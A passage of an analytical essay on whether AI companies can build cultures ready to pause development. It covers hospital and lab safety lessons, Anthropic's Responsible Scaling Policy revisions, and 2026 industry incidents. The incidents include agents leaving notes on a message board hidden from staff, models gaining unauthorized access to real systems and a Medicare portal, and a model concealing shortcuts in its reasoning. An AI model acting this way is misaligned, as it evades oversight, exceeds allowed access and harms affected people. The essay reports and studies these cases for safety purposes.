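In a comment, he reported further conversations with people in biology, who found some rules excessive, such as washing their hands for a full 15 minutes after a spill. They thought these rules were meant to protect the institution from blame, and learned to ignore them. Hospitals have a similar problem with alarms. Chassin and Loeb estimate that perhaps 85 to 99 percent of medical device alarms do not signal danger, and staff respond by turning them down, switching them off or ignoring them.

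Another commenter described a high-security lab where his wife had worked with covid and other viruses. Staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam, but they still put off replacing filters, batteries and ultraviolet lamps, and sometimes worked through the night to finish an experiment. The commenter thought the staff had become overconfident because nothing bad had happened yet.

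The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. People break a rule or accept a warning sign, nothing happens, and the exception gradually becomes normal. Weick and Sutcliffe give a related example from the 2003 loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. NASA staff took the damage to the shuttle less seriously because they had classed it as a familiar maintenance problem with its tiles.

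The lab stories are anecdotes, one of them second-hand, and they don't show how often labs break their rules or how often this harms anyone. They do suggest that knowing about a danger is not enough to keep people careful. The staff in the virus lab were highly educated and knew what the viruses could do, but they still grew careless.

### Better comparisons

Raemon conceded in his 2022 notes that hospitals, power plants and aircraft carriers may not be very relevant to AI research. These organizations repeat roughly the same work, and a mistake usually leads to an accident quickly. Researchers do something new each time and may not learn of a mistake for years. He suspected that designing new aircraft would be a closer match than flying them, but he didn't know where to read about it.

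Yoav Hollander, who has worked for many years on testing chips and self-driving cars, made a similar case in a comment on *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*. Companies in those industries build something new in stages, and a bad enough error can waste billions of dollars. They often have a separate testing team, which may be larger than the design team, to find as many important bugs as possible each day. A self-driving car might first operate only in certain areas, weather and hours. The company loosens these limits only after further testing, much of it in simulation. Senior leaders, including the chief executive, review the evidence and decide whether to release the product, wait or release a limited version.

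This is closer to the plan Raemon described, which involves repeated decisions about whether the next model is safe. It also partly addresses goodharting, because the testers succeed by finding problems and don't have to explain a delay to the design team's managers. These projects run at high speed for several years, so careful testing doesn't have to wait for a decade of cultural change.

But the comparison has limits. Chips can be tested against a specification, while nobody can fully specify what an aligned AI should do. An AI might also behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested, which a chip can't do. Hollander was unsure that the plan would work for AI, and said that safety is usually not a major concern in chip design, where failure mainly costs money. Leaders can also still decide to go ahead after reviewing the evidence.

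Another commenter suggested using quality engineers, who in regulated manufacturing check every proposed change against the rules and can veto it. AI companies could hire these engineers from other industries, but would first need workable rules for them to enforce.

Temple, also commenting on the post, thought that such rules had to come from governments. He argued that fear of fines and public embarrassment makes companies develop a culture of responsibility, and that probably nothing else will. He predicted that almost any company with highly developed risk management would have a regulator behind it, and he considered pure self-regulation by AI companies futile.

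In his notes on biology labs, Raemon wrote that outside rules could slow AI development, which he would welcome, but would not create the internal culture he had in mind. He expected staff to resist rules that made no sense to them. He also thought that even the best regulations he could imagine real bureaucracies enforcing would not be enough for AGI, so a company that meant to build it would have to do much better than the law required.

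The hospital evidence supports each of them in part. American hospitals are heavily regulated, yet Chassin and Loeb found that the five principles would be unrecognizable in an average hospital's daily work, so regulation is not sufficient. The children's hospitals that joined the safety network went beyond what the law required, which suggests that organizations can improve without being forced. But those hospitals were already regulated, as were the nuclear plants and air traffic controllers in the original HRO research, so none of these cases shows that an unregulated company could become highly reliable on its own.

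## Evidence from the AI companies since 2023

In September 2023, six months after Raemon published his post, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from its models. Raemon had asked for a written plan for stopping, and the RSP is the closest thing to one, although Anthropic has since removed most of the part about stopping.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

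In the original policy, Anthropic promised to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards much stronger models would need.

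A company without the required safeguards would have to wait until it had them. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures. Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

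In January 2024, Raemon was unsure whether the policy would really constrain Anthropic. The company both set the thresholds and judged whether its models had reached them, so a lot depended on whether it judged itself honestly. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it found small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It considered the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Reporting the delay suggests that Anthropic was checking its compliance, but the longer interval shows how easily it could loosen its own rules.

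Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did change what people there worked on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the company's, credits the RSP with getting teams to build defences against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden help. Engineers had to add filters to the systems that serve customers while keeping those systems fast and cheap. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests being blocked and made sure that partner companies offering the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the RSP, some would have done their part and others wouldn't, and the defences would have been weak. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

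Raemon had worried about safety measures that need many people to cooperate, and here a written rule seems to have helped. But the filters allowed Anthropic to keep selling its models, and a pause would have required much more from the same people.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement, and Karnofsky gave his own, largely similar reasons the same day.

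The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models become available before such studies finish.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached a threshold. But ambiguous results made a weak case for action, and governments had meanwhile turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth.

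Some of the safeguards were more than any single company could achieve. The higher levels seemed to require protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft by states. The research organization RAND describes the strongest such protection as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years they would build models needing protection from states. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready only if it paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its models heavily enough to have a similar effect. He didn't think it should do either.

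He also expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its rivals raised money and hired more easily. He could imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he couldn't define them well enough to commit to a pause in advance.

Karnofsky thought the unreachable requirements had also distorted Anthropic's risk assessment. Under the old rules, the company would constantly have had to argue that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were good enough, because admitting otherwise would have had such serious consequences. He expects the company to be more honest now that an alarming conclusion doesn't bring an automatic penalty. The pressure he describes is close to the goodharting that Raemon warned about, though Raemon blamed people who don't care about the purpose of the rules rather than rules that nobody could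 meet.

Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one such goal almost three months early, when it built an automated system for finding jailbreaks. This mildly supports his approach, though a company that chooses only achievable goals may leave out the most important ones.

### The critics' reply

Some readers on LessWrong thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who was tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Another commenter said that people had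 made career decisions because of the promise. A third thought that a cautious company that speeds up to match reckless ones is no longer cautious.

Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies and that he had always expected them to change a great deal. He didn't accept that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, because the new version had taken a year of hard work after he began pushing for it in February 2025. One commenter complained that people were ignoring the money at stake. Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich when the company went public, and Karnofsky is married to one of its founders.

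The critics are right that the promise gave little protection. A year of internal work is a real obstacle to changing a policy, but the company's leaders overcame it before the promise had forced them to pause. The change was not necessarily a mistake, though. If Karnofsky is right that pausing alone would mostly help less careful companies, keeping the promise could have made the world less safe.

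### The threshold and the delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains a much narrower promise. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". The board approves any changes to the policy after consulting a separate trust.

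A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold progress (9 × 9).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic attributed the decision to its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not to what it had observed in current ones. Karnofsky had associated a similar threshold in the old policy with protection against states, which he thought would require a pause. So Anthropic had withdrawn its promise less than nine months before it might have had to keep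 it.

Twenty days after the filing, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build stronger ones. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would erase nearly half its lead.

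*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement.

This is some evidence against Raemon, because a company postponed a major training run before an accident forced it to and found other work for many of its staff. But six weeks is much shorter than the indefinite pause he had in mind, and Anthropic's leaders chose the timing themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it possible to build AI safely.

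### Competition or culture

Anthropic's explanation for dropping the promise is mostly about competition. In version 3.4 it argues that if one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It argued similarly in June 2026 when it called for a coordinated pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Raemon, by contrast, mentioned rivals mainly as places where frustrated researchers might go, and expected much of the trouble to come from within the company. Anthropic's leaders withdrew the promise before staff had to carry it out, so the episode doesn't test most of the obstacles he described.

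Competition doesn't explain everything, though. Anthropic still had close rivals in November when it delayed a model. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to reach convenient conclusions also fits Raemon's warning that people struggle to notice evidence that would force them to abandon a major plan. Raemon foresaw that a careful plan would depend on whether a company's leaders were willing to stop, but he did not discuss leaders who care about the danger and conclude that stopping while others continued would make it worse.

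### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused training over safety for the first time after the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026, though only partially, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy committed it to pausing development. It kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold after the two weeks, but continued smaller runs and product work. So a company with a written commitment to pause did stop some of its most important work. But it was worse at noticing the danger, since for months before the break-in its agents had left one another notes on a message board that staff didn't know about.

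Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. This is close to the "pause roles" that others had proposed, and it shows that a large company can reassign people quickly. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use, much as Raemon feared. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping altogether.

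OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, where it found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only after gathering more records for an outside review. The company looked hard once it had a reason to, but it had gone about half a year without noticing the January incident.

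In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This shows that OpenAI can act on an unwelcome result even when a release is near. But OpenAI continued development and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision doesn't show whether it would halt training of a model it only suspected was dangerous.

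OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. Other companies can learn from these cases, as high-reliability organizations try to learn from their own mistakes. But Information Age reported in November that Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Readers can't tell from the published cases how many others the company missed, or how promptly it told the people affected.

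Google reported in October 2026 that it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned its shortcuts less, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Companies read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so the error made the model harder to monitor. Anthropic had also accidentally trained on some models' reasoning. Both companies noticed and disclosed the problem, which is encouraging, but their disclosures don't show how many similar errors they missed, and Google's doesn't show whether it would stop a project over a more serious one.

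METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In October it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, adds that the models may already have crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees, so it was willing to let critics look for problems. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the conclusions hard for others to check. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving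 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but its review can't make the company slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Amodei had called for a slowdown while METR was doing its assessment.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is a good sign, since Raemon wanted staff who understood the danger and would agree with a pause. But signing a letter is much easier than accepting the end of one's own project. The signatories asked for coordination, and the letter doesn't show how many of them would stay at their company if it stopped alone.

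### What outsiders require and propose

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a company to be ready to stop. Under one of its measures, companies proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. One of Karnofsky's critics cited this measure to dispute his view that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause under certain circumstances. The measure covers development as well as release, so on paper it goes further than Anthropic's current policy. But the critic also pointed out that companies use the methods in their own safety policies to decide what is acceptable. A company under pressure to find its model safe would face the same pressure when making that decision.

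Outside auditors could check that judgement. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers might notice that staff had skipped a test, but not that staff had chosen a test because they expected the model to pass it. An auditor of safety culture would have to find out how engineers treat warnings, whether they feel free to report problems, and what managers do when a bad result threatens a deadline.

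Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some who have nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators could observe much of this directly, and they would be more independent if the company couldn't send them away. They would still need a sound way to measure culture. The hospital study that linked safety culture to less harm relied on hospitals' ratings of themselves, and an AI company could easily rate itself too highly.
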